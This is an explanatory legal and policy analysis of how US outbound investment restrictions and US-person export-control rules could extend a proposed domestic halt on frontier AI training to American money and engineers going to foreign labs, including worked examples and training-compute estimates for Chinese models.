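# US Outbound Investment Restrictions and US-Person Rules as Reach over Foreign AI Development

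## Why a domestic halt raises the question of money and expertise abroad

US outbound investment restrictions and US-person rules are federal rules that limit what Americans may do for technology companies in other countries. The investment restrictions, run by the Treasury Department, have since 2 January 2025 prohibited some American investments in Chinese technology companies and required investors to report others. The US-person rules are part of the Commerce Department's export controls, and they bar Americans from helping with certain foreign activities even when no American product changes hands. Officials wrote both to slow military rivals, above all China. Members of Congress have now proposed letting the government stop work on dangerous AI models, but a stop that binds only labs in the United States would leave American investors and engineers free to carry on elsewhere. The two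 sets of rules could also be used to restrict that activity abroad.

Suppose Washington orders a domestic halt, a legally binding stop on training AI models above some level of computing power or capability. A week later, a California venture fund invests $300 million in a Paris lab, and a US citizen who was an engineer at one of the halted labs takes a job there. Would any US law forbid either act?

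US law ordinarily wouldn't stop an investor from funding an AI lab in Paris or an engineer from going to work there. The Treasury rule covers companies tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, so it wouldn't block the investment. The engineer could take the job unless the work supported a use that Commerce restricts, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Trade-secret law would bar the engineer from taking the old employer's files, but not from using general skill and experience. If the lab were in Shanghai, Treasury might prohibit the investment or require a report of it, depending on what the lab builds. Whether the engineer could work there would still depend largely on what the work was for.

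### What a frontier lab needs

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the leading level of capability. It needs chips, money, skilled people and know-how. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill before Congress, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to do that many, so a lab would have to run about 32,000 of them at once to finish in three months.

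The money is on a similar scale. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill defines "large" developers as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, and "very large" ones as those that have spent at least $10 billion. There are also revenue tests. These thresholds cover the companies the drafters most wanted to regulate, so they are a poor guide to the minimum a lab needs. Still, a lab that spends this much needs wealthy investors.

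US law has a different tool for each need. For hardware, export controls cover chips and access to them through cloud services. Treasury handles money. Commerce's rules on "support", its term for the ways an American can help a restricted foreign activity, cover skilled people. Know-how is harder to control. Sending a technical document across the border can count as an export, and so can showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States (a "deemed export"). But much of what a lab knows about training large models is in its engineers' heads and leaves with them, so the practical way to control it is to control whom they may work for.

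A domestic halt would push money and people abroad more than chips, most of which would stay in American data centers. A fund that can no longer back the next big training run at home will look for one abroad, and foreign recruiters will start calling engineers whose projects have stopped. Hardware controls don't restrict this investment or hiring.

Money and engineers seem to be of little use to a lab without chips, so hardware controls probably matter most for a lab starting from nothing. Restrictions on money and expertise matter more when a lab already has chips but lacks funding or people who have managed a very large training run.

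### Treasury, Commerce and their powers

Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program (the outbound program) covers US investments in what the heading of *31 CFR Part 850*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, calls "certain national security technologies and products in countries of concern". Its legal authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. In December 2025 Congress also gave outbound controls their own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act).

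The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a large rulebook mostly about goods, software and technology. The rules on support are a small part of the EAR.

The outbound program starts from a list of countries. The EAR are more mixed, since some of their limits on weapons work apply anywhere, but their controls on advanced computing also grew out of worry about China's military. If the worry is rivalry, American money in an ally's lab is harmless and perhaps welcome. A halt for safety reasons would have to reach further, because if a model above some level of capability is dangerous whoever builds it, a lab in Paris or Abu Dhabi is as much of a problem as one in Shanghai. Using these rules to support a halt would therefore mean applying them to friendly countries, which nobody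 designed them to do.

### Who counts as a US person

Both sets of rules regulate "US persons". For the outbound program, the Code of Federal Regulations' *U.S. person* (2024) defines the term as covering US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), entities organized under US law together with their foreign branches, and "any person in the United States".

That last phrase brings in foreigners, but only for as long as they stay. Here is how the definition applies to the people and firms that a halt would affect:

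| Who | US person? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in Paris | Yes | Citizenship counts everywhere |
| Green-card holder working in Singapore | Yes, while the status lasts | Permanent residence counts everywhere |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | Yes | Is in the United States |
| The same engineer after moving to Toronto | No | Has left, and has no other tie on the list |
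| Venture fund organized in Delaware | Yes | Organized under US law |
| London branch of a US company | Yes | Foreign branches count |
| British subsidiary of a US company | No | Organized under British law |

The American engineer in Paris remains a US person after moving unless they give up citizenship. The engineer on a work visa loses that status on leaving the United States. A halt could itself cause that departure, since someone whose right to stay depends on a job may have to leave when the job ends. While in San Francisco, this engineer counts as a US person when helping a foreign project, but as a foreign national when a colleague shares controlled technology.

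The British subsidiary is a smaller gap than it appears because the outbound program requires the American parent to police the investments of foreign companies it controls. The EAR's rules on support use nearly the same definition of US person, but add refugees and people with asylum, who therefore stay covered after they travel abroad.

The wording could have been different. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person; U.S. person*, from the sanctions that followed Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea, is almost identical. But an older sanctions rule, from the Iranian hostage crisis, is broader. It applies to a "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines to include any organization that Americans own or control, wherever it is. That definition would cover the British subsidiary.

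Other definitions would exempt the engineer. *15 USC 8101* covers any US resident or national except an individual who lives outside the country and works for a foreign employer. An American who moves to Paris and joins a French lab fits that exception. If Congress copied the definition into a halt law, the law would exempt the person it most needed to cover, and quite possibly nobody would notice until engineers began to resign.

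### Territory and nationality

The definition of US person combines two old grounds on which a state may make rules. Territorial jurisdiction is authority over what happens inside a state's borders, whoever does it, and covers the visa holder in San Francisco. Nationality jurisdiction is authority over a state's own people and companies, wherever they are, and covers the citizen in Paris.

Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive who had moved to Paris, ignored subpoenas to come home and testify in a criminal trial, and a court in Washington fined him for contempt. The Supreme Court upheld the fines in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). It reasoned that Blackmer was still a citizen and owed duties to the United States, so the matter was between a government and its citizen and did not involve France's rights.

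The same logic applies to engineers. France decides what a lab in Paris may train, but the United States can forbid an American to work there without claiming any authority over the lab. This also limits the approach, because the lab loses an employee but keeps its model and can hire someone else.

Claiming authority over a foreign lab would cause more trouble than regulating the Americans who invest in it or work there. When US sanctions on Cuba and Iran began to affect European companies in 1996, the European Union forbade those companies to comply. A government is much less likely to respond that way to a rule that binds only Americans, though it might well resent one that caused its leading lab to lose much of its staff.

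Congress can regulate citizens abroad, but American courts presume that a federal statute applies only at home unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. A halt law that simply banned training above a threshold would therefore probably not cover the engineer in Paris. Congress would have to write foreign conduct into the law, or the president would have to find the authority in a statute like IEEPA that already covers foreign dealings.

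### What Congress has proposed

No US halt law is in force, but pressure for some kind of brake grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If France joined such an effort, French law could stop the lab in Paris, and Washington would have little need to police the Americans inside it. US-person rules therefore matter most if the United States moves first or alone.

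Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most sweeping proposal, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to the September report *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A narrower House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Department could also order emergency action against systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

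*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three other proposals as the serious ones on frontier AI. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest and comes closest to a halt in the sense used here. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing center, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing their models.

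Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls this "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe in all three proposals apply to developers and their models, and none concerns American money or staff going to a lab abroad.

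The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending one developer's work on a named model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the secretary made a fresh finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. None of the nine sections in the summary from Rep. Trahan's office covers investment in foreign labs or help to them.

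The July text has some reach beyond the halted company. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the suspended work. An engineer who moved to the halted lab's London affiliate and kept working on the same model would therefore be breaking the order, and a fund that knowingly paid for that work might be too. An engineer who joined an unrelated lab in Paris and started on a different model would not be breaking it, and neither would the fund in the scenario.

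Another clause in the July bill could hinder a wider response. It would make these emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would not count as authority unless they expressly referred to the section. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, with no requirement that it be American.

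Treasury or BIS might cut off the Paris lab's American investors and staff because its next model looked about to cause a disaster. If the lab had customers in the United States, it could then argue that the government was limiting its development in a way the statute prohibits. The government would reply that it was regulating Americans and that the lab could still train whatever it liked. But the clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting development, and the order's whole purpose would be to slow the lab down. An order based on ordinary national-security grounds, as the existing China rules are, would have a much better chance of surviving that challenge.

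## How the Treasury outbound investment program works

In October 2026 Treasury proposed a much stricter outbound program that would ban most new private investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. Until Treasury finalizes it, investors have to follow the rule issued in 2024.

### From executive order to rule

President Joe Biden started the program with Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. The order used IEEPA to declare a national emergency over countries that develop sensitive technology for military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking purposes. Its annex listed only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Biden directed the treasury secretary to ban the most threatening investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and to require reports of other investments in those sectors.

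The US Treasury published its final rule, with an accompanying explanation, as *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). It argued that American investors bring management help, prestige, contacts with skilled people and easier access to further funding, as well as capital. China has plenty of investors of its own, so a Beijing start-up could probably replace $5 million more easily than it could replace a well-known California fund that helps it hire. This reasoning explains much of the rule's design, which is strict about investors who are closely involved with a company and lenient about those who only hold its shares.

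Some commenters on the draft warned that investors from other countries would replace American ones and that American firms would lose out. Treasury agreed that the rule would work better if allies adopted similar ones. It also accepted that other investors, including some from countries that aren't US allies, might replace Americans in the banned deals, but said it couldn't estimate how often. Treasury expected the security benefits to outweigh the costs but didn't quantify those benefits, so the case for the program depends heavily on a judgment about how easily other investors could replace Americans.

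Treasury published an outline of the rule on the day of the order and received 60 comment letters. It published a full draft in June 2024 and received over 40 more. Treasury issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. Treasury's new Office of Global Transactions runs the program, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2024).

### Which companies count

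The program applies to an investment only if the investor is a US person, or if a US person controls the investor or helps to run it. Nearly every American fund is a US person, so the harder question is usually whether the company it wants to invest in is a "covered foreign person".

The simplest kind of covered foreign person is a Chinese company that does work on the rule's list, such as developing certain AI systems. The rule counts a company as Chinese if it is organized, headquartered or mainly operating in China. It also counts a company anywhere in the world, even one with no office in China, if Chinese persons own at least 50% of it. Those owners can be individual Chinese citizens, as long as they aren't also US citizens or green-card holders.

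Suppose a Chinese engineer in San Francisco loses a job and a work visa because of a halt, then starts a lab in Singapore and keeps 60% of the shares. American funds would face the same limits on investing in that lab as in one in Shanghai, though they would face none if the founder were Indian.

The rule also covers some foreign companies because of their ties to Chinese companies. A foreign company is covered if it has shares in, a board seat on or contractual control over one or more Chinese companies that do listed work, and if those companies together account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. Any one of the four measures is enough. The total leaves out any Chinese company that accounts for less than $50,000 a year.

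A Paris lab that spends $200 million a year, including $30 million through a research subsidiary in Beijing, is not covered by the rule because the subsidiary accounts for 15% of its spending. The rule would cover the lab if it moved most of its research to the Beijing subsidiary, even if all its customers were in Europe.

### Which deals count

The rule covers only certain ways of putting money into a company. An American makes a "covered transaction" by doing any of the following, directly or indirectly:

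- buying shares in a covered foreign person, or buying something that can turn into shares, such as a convertible note;
- lending to it on terms more typical of an owner than a lender, such as a share of the profits or a right to appoint directors;
- converting a note or similar instrument into shares;
- setting up or expanding operations in China that will do listed work;
- forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner to do listed work;
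- investing in a foreign fund that will probably back Chinese companies in the three sectors, if the fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover.

The list doesn't include ordinary bank loans, software licenses or research contracts, although export controls may apply to what the American provides under a license or contract. A Chinese lab could therefore borrow from an American bank to build a data center, provided the bank took only interest and the usual security.

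Under the item about new operations, an American lab that responded to a halt by opening a training center in Beijing would probably be making a covered transaction, but a lab that opened the same center in London would not.

### Exceptions

The rule generally exempts purchases of publicly traded shares, whatever the company does. A US pension fund could buy stock in a Chinese AI developer on the Hong Kong exchange without telling Treasury. The exception also covers index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. Buying shares from another shareholder gives the company no new money, and small shareholders rarely give it advice or introductions. The exception doesn't apply if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders, so the rule would cover a purchase that came with a board seat.

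Limited partners, who put money into a fund but leave the decisions to its managers, have their own exception. If the fund is American, the fund itself has to comply, and its limited partners face little risk under the rule. The rule matters more for Americans who invest through a foreign fund.

In its 2024 draft, Treasury proposed two versions of this exception, one for passive investors whose commitment was no more than half of the fund's assets and one for any commitment up to $1 million. The final rule excepts commitments of up to $2 million, and larger ones if the fund agrees by contract not to use the American investor's money for deals that the rule restricts. With such a contract, an American could put $50 million into a Singapore fund that also invests in a Beijing lab. The contract keeps that money out of the lab, but the American's commitment may free other investors' money to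 go in.

Narrower exceptions also allow an American to buy out a company's Chinese owners, move money within a corporate group for work that isn't on the list, or honor a binding commitment made before the program began. Treasury can also exempt some deals involving countries with similar controls, as well as individual deals it finds to be in the national interest.

### What investors have to find out and report

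If no exception applies, the company's activities determine whether the deal is a "prohibited transaction" or a "notifiable" one, which the investor must report. The rule bans investment in a company that designs an AI system only for certain military, intelligence or surveillance uses, or that trains one with more than 10^25 operations. It requires reports for some less sensitive uses and for systems trained with more than 10^23 operations.

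A private Chinese company might not publish any of this information, so whether the rule applies depends on what the investor knew. The US Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024) defines this broadly to include actual knowledge, awareness that something is highly probable, and "reason to know". An investor who fails to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" can count as having had reason to know.

When the US Treasury judges an investor's inquiry into a company, it says it will consider what the investor asked the company, whether the investor sought contractual promises about the company's status, whether it used public information and commercial databases, and whether it tried to get non-public information. Evasive answers from the company, or a refusal to make contractual promises, are warning signs. Deliberately avoiding the facts also counts against the investor.

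This standard is more lenient than strict liability, which would hold a careful fund liable even if the company had lied to it. It also limits what the program can prevent, because a Chinese lab that convincingly understates its training compute could take American money, and the investor might have broken no rule. If the investor later learns the truth, it must tell Treasury.

The investor in a notifiable deal must file a notice with Treasury within 30 days after the deal closes. An investor who discovers after closing that the rule covered the deal must file within 30 days of the discovery. The notice describes the investor, the deal, the company and the technology. The investor's chief executive or another authorized person must certify it, and the investor must keep the records for ten years. Treasury expected each notice to take 50 to 90 hours of work.

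Investors who file a notice don't need Treasury's approval, and the company may already have spent the money by the time Treasury reads it. Treasury can see from the notices where American capital is going, which could help it decide what to ban next.

Treasury has received fewer notices than the 318 a year it forecast in the 2024 rule. Its October 2026 proposal, US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reports about 100 in the first 21 months, or roughly 57 a year. Treasury had padded the forecast, since its data on past investments implied only about 106 relevant deals a year, but notices arrived at about half even that rate. Banned deals would produce no notices if investors obeyed the rule, which explains some of the gap. Investors may also have abandoned legal deals to avoid the trouble, or failed to report them. Treasury says it has been monitoring investments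 that may have gone unreported.

### Foreign companies that Americans own or run

The rule still applies when an American fund invests through a subsidiary in London. A foreign company is a "controlled foreign entity" if a US person holds more than half of its voting shares or of the voting power on its board. A foreign fund is also one if its general partner or investment adviser is a US person. The US person must report the entity's notifiable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent any deal that would be prohibited if a US person made it.

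When an American company owns more than 50% of an intermediate company, the rule credits it with the intermediate company's whole stake in any company further down the chain. Otherwise, the rule multiplies the two percentages. Suppose an American company owns 60% of a Dutch company, which owns 51% of a Singapore company. The rule credits the American company with the full 51%, rather than the 30.6% that multiplying would give, so the Singapore company is a controlled foreign entity. If the American company owned only 50% of the Dutch company, it would be credited with 25.5%, and the Singapore company would not be a controlled foreign entity.

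The rule can also apply to Americans who help run foreign funds that no American controls. Suppose a US citizen sits on the investment committee of a Hong Kong fund that wants to buy part of a Beijing lab. The rule forbids the citizen from "knowingly directing" the purchase if an American fund couldn't legally make it. This ban applies to people who have the authority to make such decisions, or take a substantial part in them, and use it to order or approve the deal. The law firm Pillsbury describes them as individuals in executive or director roles.

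The citizen can avoid liability by recusal, which means taking no part in the decision, making no recommendation, signing no approval documents and staying out of negotiations with the lab. The other committee members can then approve the investment, so the Hong Kong fund loses one person's judgment on the deal, but the ban doesn't keep the fund's money out of the lab.

The penalties come from IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 (adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a prohibited $300 million investment could bring a penalty of up to $600 million. A person who willfully breaks the rule can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake, and it considers voluntary disclosure when deciding how to respond.

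### A convertible note in a Cayman company

Many Chinese start-ups raise foreign money through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Suppose a Delaware venture fund wants to buy a $5 million convertible note from one such holding company, which owns a Beijing subsidiary that trains AI models.

The fund is organized under US law, so it is a US person. The Beijing subsidiary is a Chinese company, and it is a covered foreign person if its models are on the list. But the fund is buying from the Cayman parent, so its lawyer asks for the group's accounts. Only a quarter of the group's revenue comes through Beijing, because a sister company in Singapore handles most of the sales. However, the Beijing lab accounts for $30 million of the group's $40 million in annual operating expenses, and that 75% share makes the parent a covered foreign person too.

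A convertible note is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares, so buying one counts as a covered transaction even before the exchange. The exception for publicly traded securities doesn't apply because the note isn't publicly traded. The $2 million exception is for limited partners in funds, and the 2024 rule has no equivalent for small direct investments, so cutting the note to $1.5 million wouldn't exempt it.

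Whether the fund can buy the note now depends on what the Beijing lab has trained. If its largest model took 10^24 operations to train, and none of its systems is meant for a banned use, the fund can buy the note but must report it to Treasury within 30 days. If the largest model took 3 × 10^25, the fund can't buy the note. If the lab makes only small models for uses that aren't on the list, neither the lab nor its parent is a covered foreign person, and the fund can buy the note without reporting it.

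If the company won't disclose its training compute, the fund should treat that as a warning sign and press for an answer, or at least a contractual promise. If the fund buys anyway and the model turns out to be over the limit, Treasury could decide the fund had reason to know. The maximum civil penalty on a $5 million purchase would be $10 million.

After buying the note and reporting it, the fund must check the company again before converting the note into shares, because the conversion is a separate covered transaction. If the Beijing lab has passed the threshold of 10^25 training operations by then, the fund can keep the loan but can't take the shares, which were presumably why it bought the note.

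### Jobs at foreign labs

The program does not regulate ordinary employment. A US citizen can join a Beijing lab, design its training runs and draw a salary without reporting anything to Treasury. The rule also excepts shares and options that an employee receives as pay.

The outbound rule can apply to a few Americans at foreign labs. An American who helps found a Beijing lab and buys shares in it is an investor. An American chief executive of a Shanghai lab who approves its purchase of another Chinese AI developer could be directing a prohibited deal, but would not break the outbound rule by hiring fifty American engineers.

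The program's scope fits awkwardly with Treasury's own explanation of the threat. Treasury restricts American investors partly because they introduce Chinese companies to skilled people, but the program does not restrict those people themselves. Any limit on their work has to come from export controls.

### What the COINS Act changed

For its first year, the program depended on a national emergency declared by the president, which lapses unless the president renews it annually. The COINS Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, made the program permanent by adding it to the Defense Production Act. A president would now need Congress to repeal the statute to end the program entirely.

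The act extends the program beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It also covers Venezuela, but only while the country remains under the Maduro regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The additions make little difference for frontier AI, since no leading lab is based in any of these countries.

The list of technologies grew to include hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, although the 2024 rule already restricted investment in some makers of supercomputers. The treasury secretary can add other technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments, according to the department's press release *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

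The act also changes the test for covering companies like the Cayman parent. The 2024 rule covers a company that gets most of its revenue from a Chinese lab or spends most of its money there. According to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*, the act drops that test and covers companies at least half owned by a covered foreign person. This would include a Beijing lab's subsidiaries around the world, but not the Cayman company, because it owns the lab. Treasury would need some other ground for covering it, such as Chinese control.

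According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the exceptions, the penalties and the president's power to exempt deals in the national interest mostly remain in place. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expects some changes to the exceptions. Investors also get a confidential way to ask Treasury whether a planned deal would be illegal, though Skadden expects the answers to be narrow. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but Skadden notes that Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff.

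The act also lets the president use IEEPA to sanction certain foreign persons connected to China. Sanctions can block all of a company's dealings with Americans, which is much more severe than a ban on investing in it. But Latham & Watkins explain that this power applies only to those who knowingly have significant operations in China's defense or surveillance technology sectors. A lab that sells a general-purpose chatbot wouldn't be covered unless it also did that kind of work.

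Congress gave Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, a period that ends on 13 March 2027.

### The October 2026 proposal

Treasury published its draft rule on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The rule would become Part 851 of the same title of federal regulations. It wouldn't apply retroactively, according to the law firm Wiley in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). Wiley's description of the covered countries omits Venezuela, presumably because US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

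The draft would replace the tiers for AI with a single ban. An American couldn't invest in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The Trump administration uses this phrase for AI in general, not for machines that surpass human intelligence. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) interprets the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including software agents, factory robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

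The main differences from the 2024 rule are these:

| | Rule in force (Part 850) | Proposal (Part 851) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| AI developers | Ban, report or no restriction, depending on use and training compute | Ban for any AI system |
| Other technologies | Semiconductors and quantum technology | Adds supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology |
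| Companies under Chinese influence | Mainly a test of ownership and location | Adds companies whose management a Chinese person can direct |
| American executives of foreign companies | Must not direct prohibited deals | Must also report notifiable deals that they direct |

In 2024 Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but rejected the idea, saying it would cost Americans much more and would sweep in commercial products with no security use. Rhodium Group attributes the reversal to how fast the technology is changing, which has made it hard to separate advanced models from the rest with any one computing threshold. A flat ban is also easier to apply, because the Delaware fund would no longer need to know how much computing power the Beijing lab had used, and the lab would gain nothing by lying about it. The drawback is the one Treasury identified in 2024, since the ban would also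 stop an American from backing a Chinese company that makes robot vacuum cleaners.

The Cayman company would probably remain covered. The draft would cover any company whose management a Chinese person can direct through shares, a contract or other means. It would also widen the definition of a company's main place of business to include where it carries out its principal activities, regardless of its headquarters address. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury wants to avoid repeating the difficulty it had with the American investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore.

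Under the 2024 rule, an American partner in a European fund could approve a notifiable Chinese deal without notifying Treasury. The draft's new duty on American executives would require that partner to file a notice personally. Rhodium Group expects this to complicate recusal and to make foreign companies see their American staff as a liability. An engineer with no say over investments would still have nothing to report.

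Another provision would prohibit any notifiable deal if the target or an affiliate were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers to be working with China's military. Since the draft already bans all investment in AI developers, the provision would matter mostly for makers of chips and data center equipment.

Reports conflict on whether the rule would exempt small deals. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, reported for the Associated Press that the rule would apply only above $50,000. In its report on one of the newly covered industries, *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), the trade publication Inside BCI found no small-deal exemption for direct investments. A $50,000 exemption would help individual investors but would not matter to a frontier lab.

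Under the draft, public shares would still be largely exempt, and a lab in Paris or Abu Dhabi with no Chinese ties could still take American money. Treasury could change the draft before issuing a final rule. Until that rule takes effect, training compute still helps determine which Chinese AI developers an American may fund.

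## Which AI developers the computing thresholds catch

Several well-known Chinese models took between 10^23 and 10^25 operations to train. American investors must report a deal above the lower threshold, and deals above the higher one are banned. Americans may therefore still fund these models' developers, though one model is within about 6% of the higher threshold.

### The criteria in force

Compute is only one of the tests, and a company has to meet just one of them. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and notifiable transactions* sets out the criteria for a ban, which appear here beside those for a report:

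| Test | Ban | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The system is designed only for such a use, or the company intends it for one | The system is designed for such a use, but the ban doesn't apply |
| Other uses | None | The company intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations |
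| Training compute, if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10^24 operations | More than 10^23 operations |

The military tests depend on small differences in wording. Suppose a Chinese company designs image-recognition software that can identify either crops or tanks. An investment in the company is reportable, but it is banned if the company intends the army to use the software. An investor may find it hard to distinguish what a product was designed for from what its maker intends.

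A lab that makes a general-purpose chatbot can avoid the military tests by not taking military customers. It would still meet a reporting test if it intended its model to find security flaws in software, no matter how little compute it used.

The threshold for biological models is lower because a model of DNA or proteins can be dangerous at a smaller size. Evo 2, an American model of DNA, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, so a Chinese equivalent would fall under the ban. A chatbot trained on some biology papers would not count as a biological model.

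These thresholds haven't changed since the rule took effect in January 2025. The US Treasury had offered alternative compute thresholds for the ban in its 2024 draft before it chose 10^25. The COINS Act sets no numerical thresholds. It lets the treasury secretary set the "technical parameters" for AI, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*, so Treasury could lower the threshold by regulation alone. The October 2026 proposal would stop using compute as a test.

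### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers rarely publish the total number of operations used in training, but outsiders can estimate it with the formula C = 6ND. C is that total, called the training compute, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) used on each token (word fragment), and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes for each parameter and token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

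The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the ban threshold and 33 times the reporting threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the ban applied.

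DeepSeek also said that this stage of training took about 2.66 million chip-hours. As a rough check, dividing the estimate by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, a believable speed for the chips DeepSeek used.

The same formula gives these results for three Chinese models from 2026, using their developers' figures:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
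|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | At least 9.4 × 10^24 |

The Kimi K2.5 figure includes the training of Kimi K2, the earlier model that Moonshot AI trained further to make K2.5. All four estimates are above the reporting threshold and below the threshold for the ban. If Treasury had set the ban threshold at 10^24, all four models would be over it.

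DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reach the 10^25 threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, and the stated figure of "more than 32 trillion" could mean 34. The formula also omits some of the computation that long documents require and any training after the main stage. V4-Pro may therefore already exceed the threshold, but only DeepSeek could confirm it.

Some models can't be classified with the formula. Alibaba said its Qwen3-Max model, from September 2025, had more than a trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, but it didn't say how many parameters the model uses per token. If the model uses more than about 46 billion, it is over the ban line.

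### How better methods weaken a fixed line

A computing threshold is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^23 (10^25 ÷ 6^2) in two years.

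A lab that wanted to match a model trained at the ban line of 10^25 operations in January 2025 would now need only about 3 × 10^23. By the middle of 2027 it could do so below the reporting line of 10^23. The estimate is uncertain, but if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the requirement would still fall to the reporting line in a little over four years instead of about two and a half.

The leading labs haven't used these savings to train smaller models. DeepSeek's training compute nearly tripled between V3 and V4-Pro, and its next large model will probably cross the ban line. Over time, the line may therefore catch more of the leading companies, while followers match earlier frontier models with too little compute to cross it. That is tolerable if the aim is to keep American money away from China's best labs, but it is a much bigger problem for a halt, which is meant to stop anyone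 from reaching a dangerous level of capability.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, chief architect of the American lab Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so most of those models would fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

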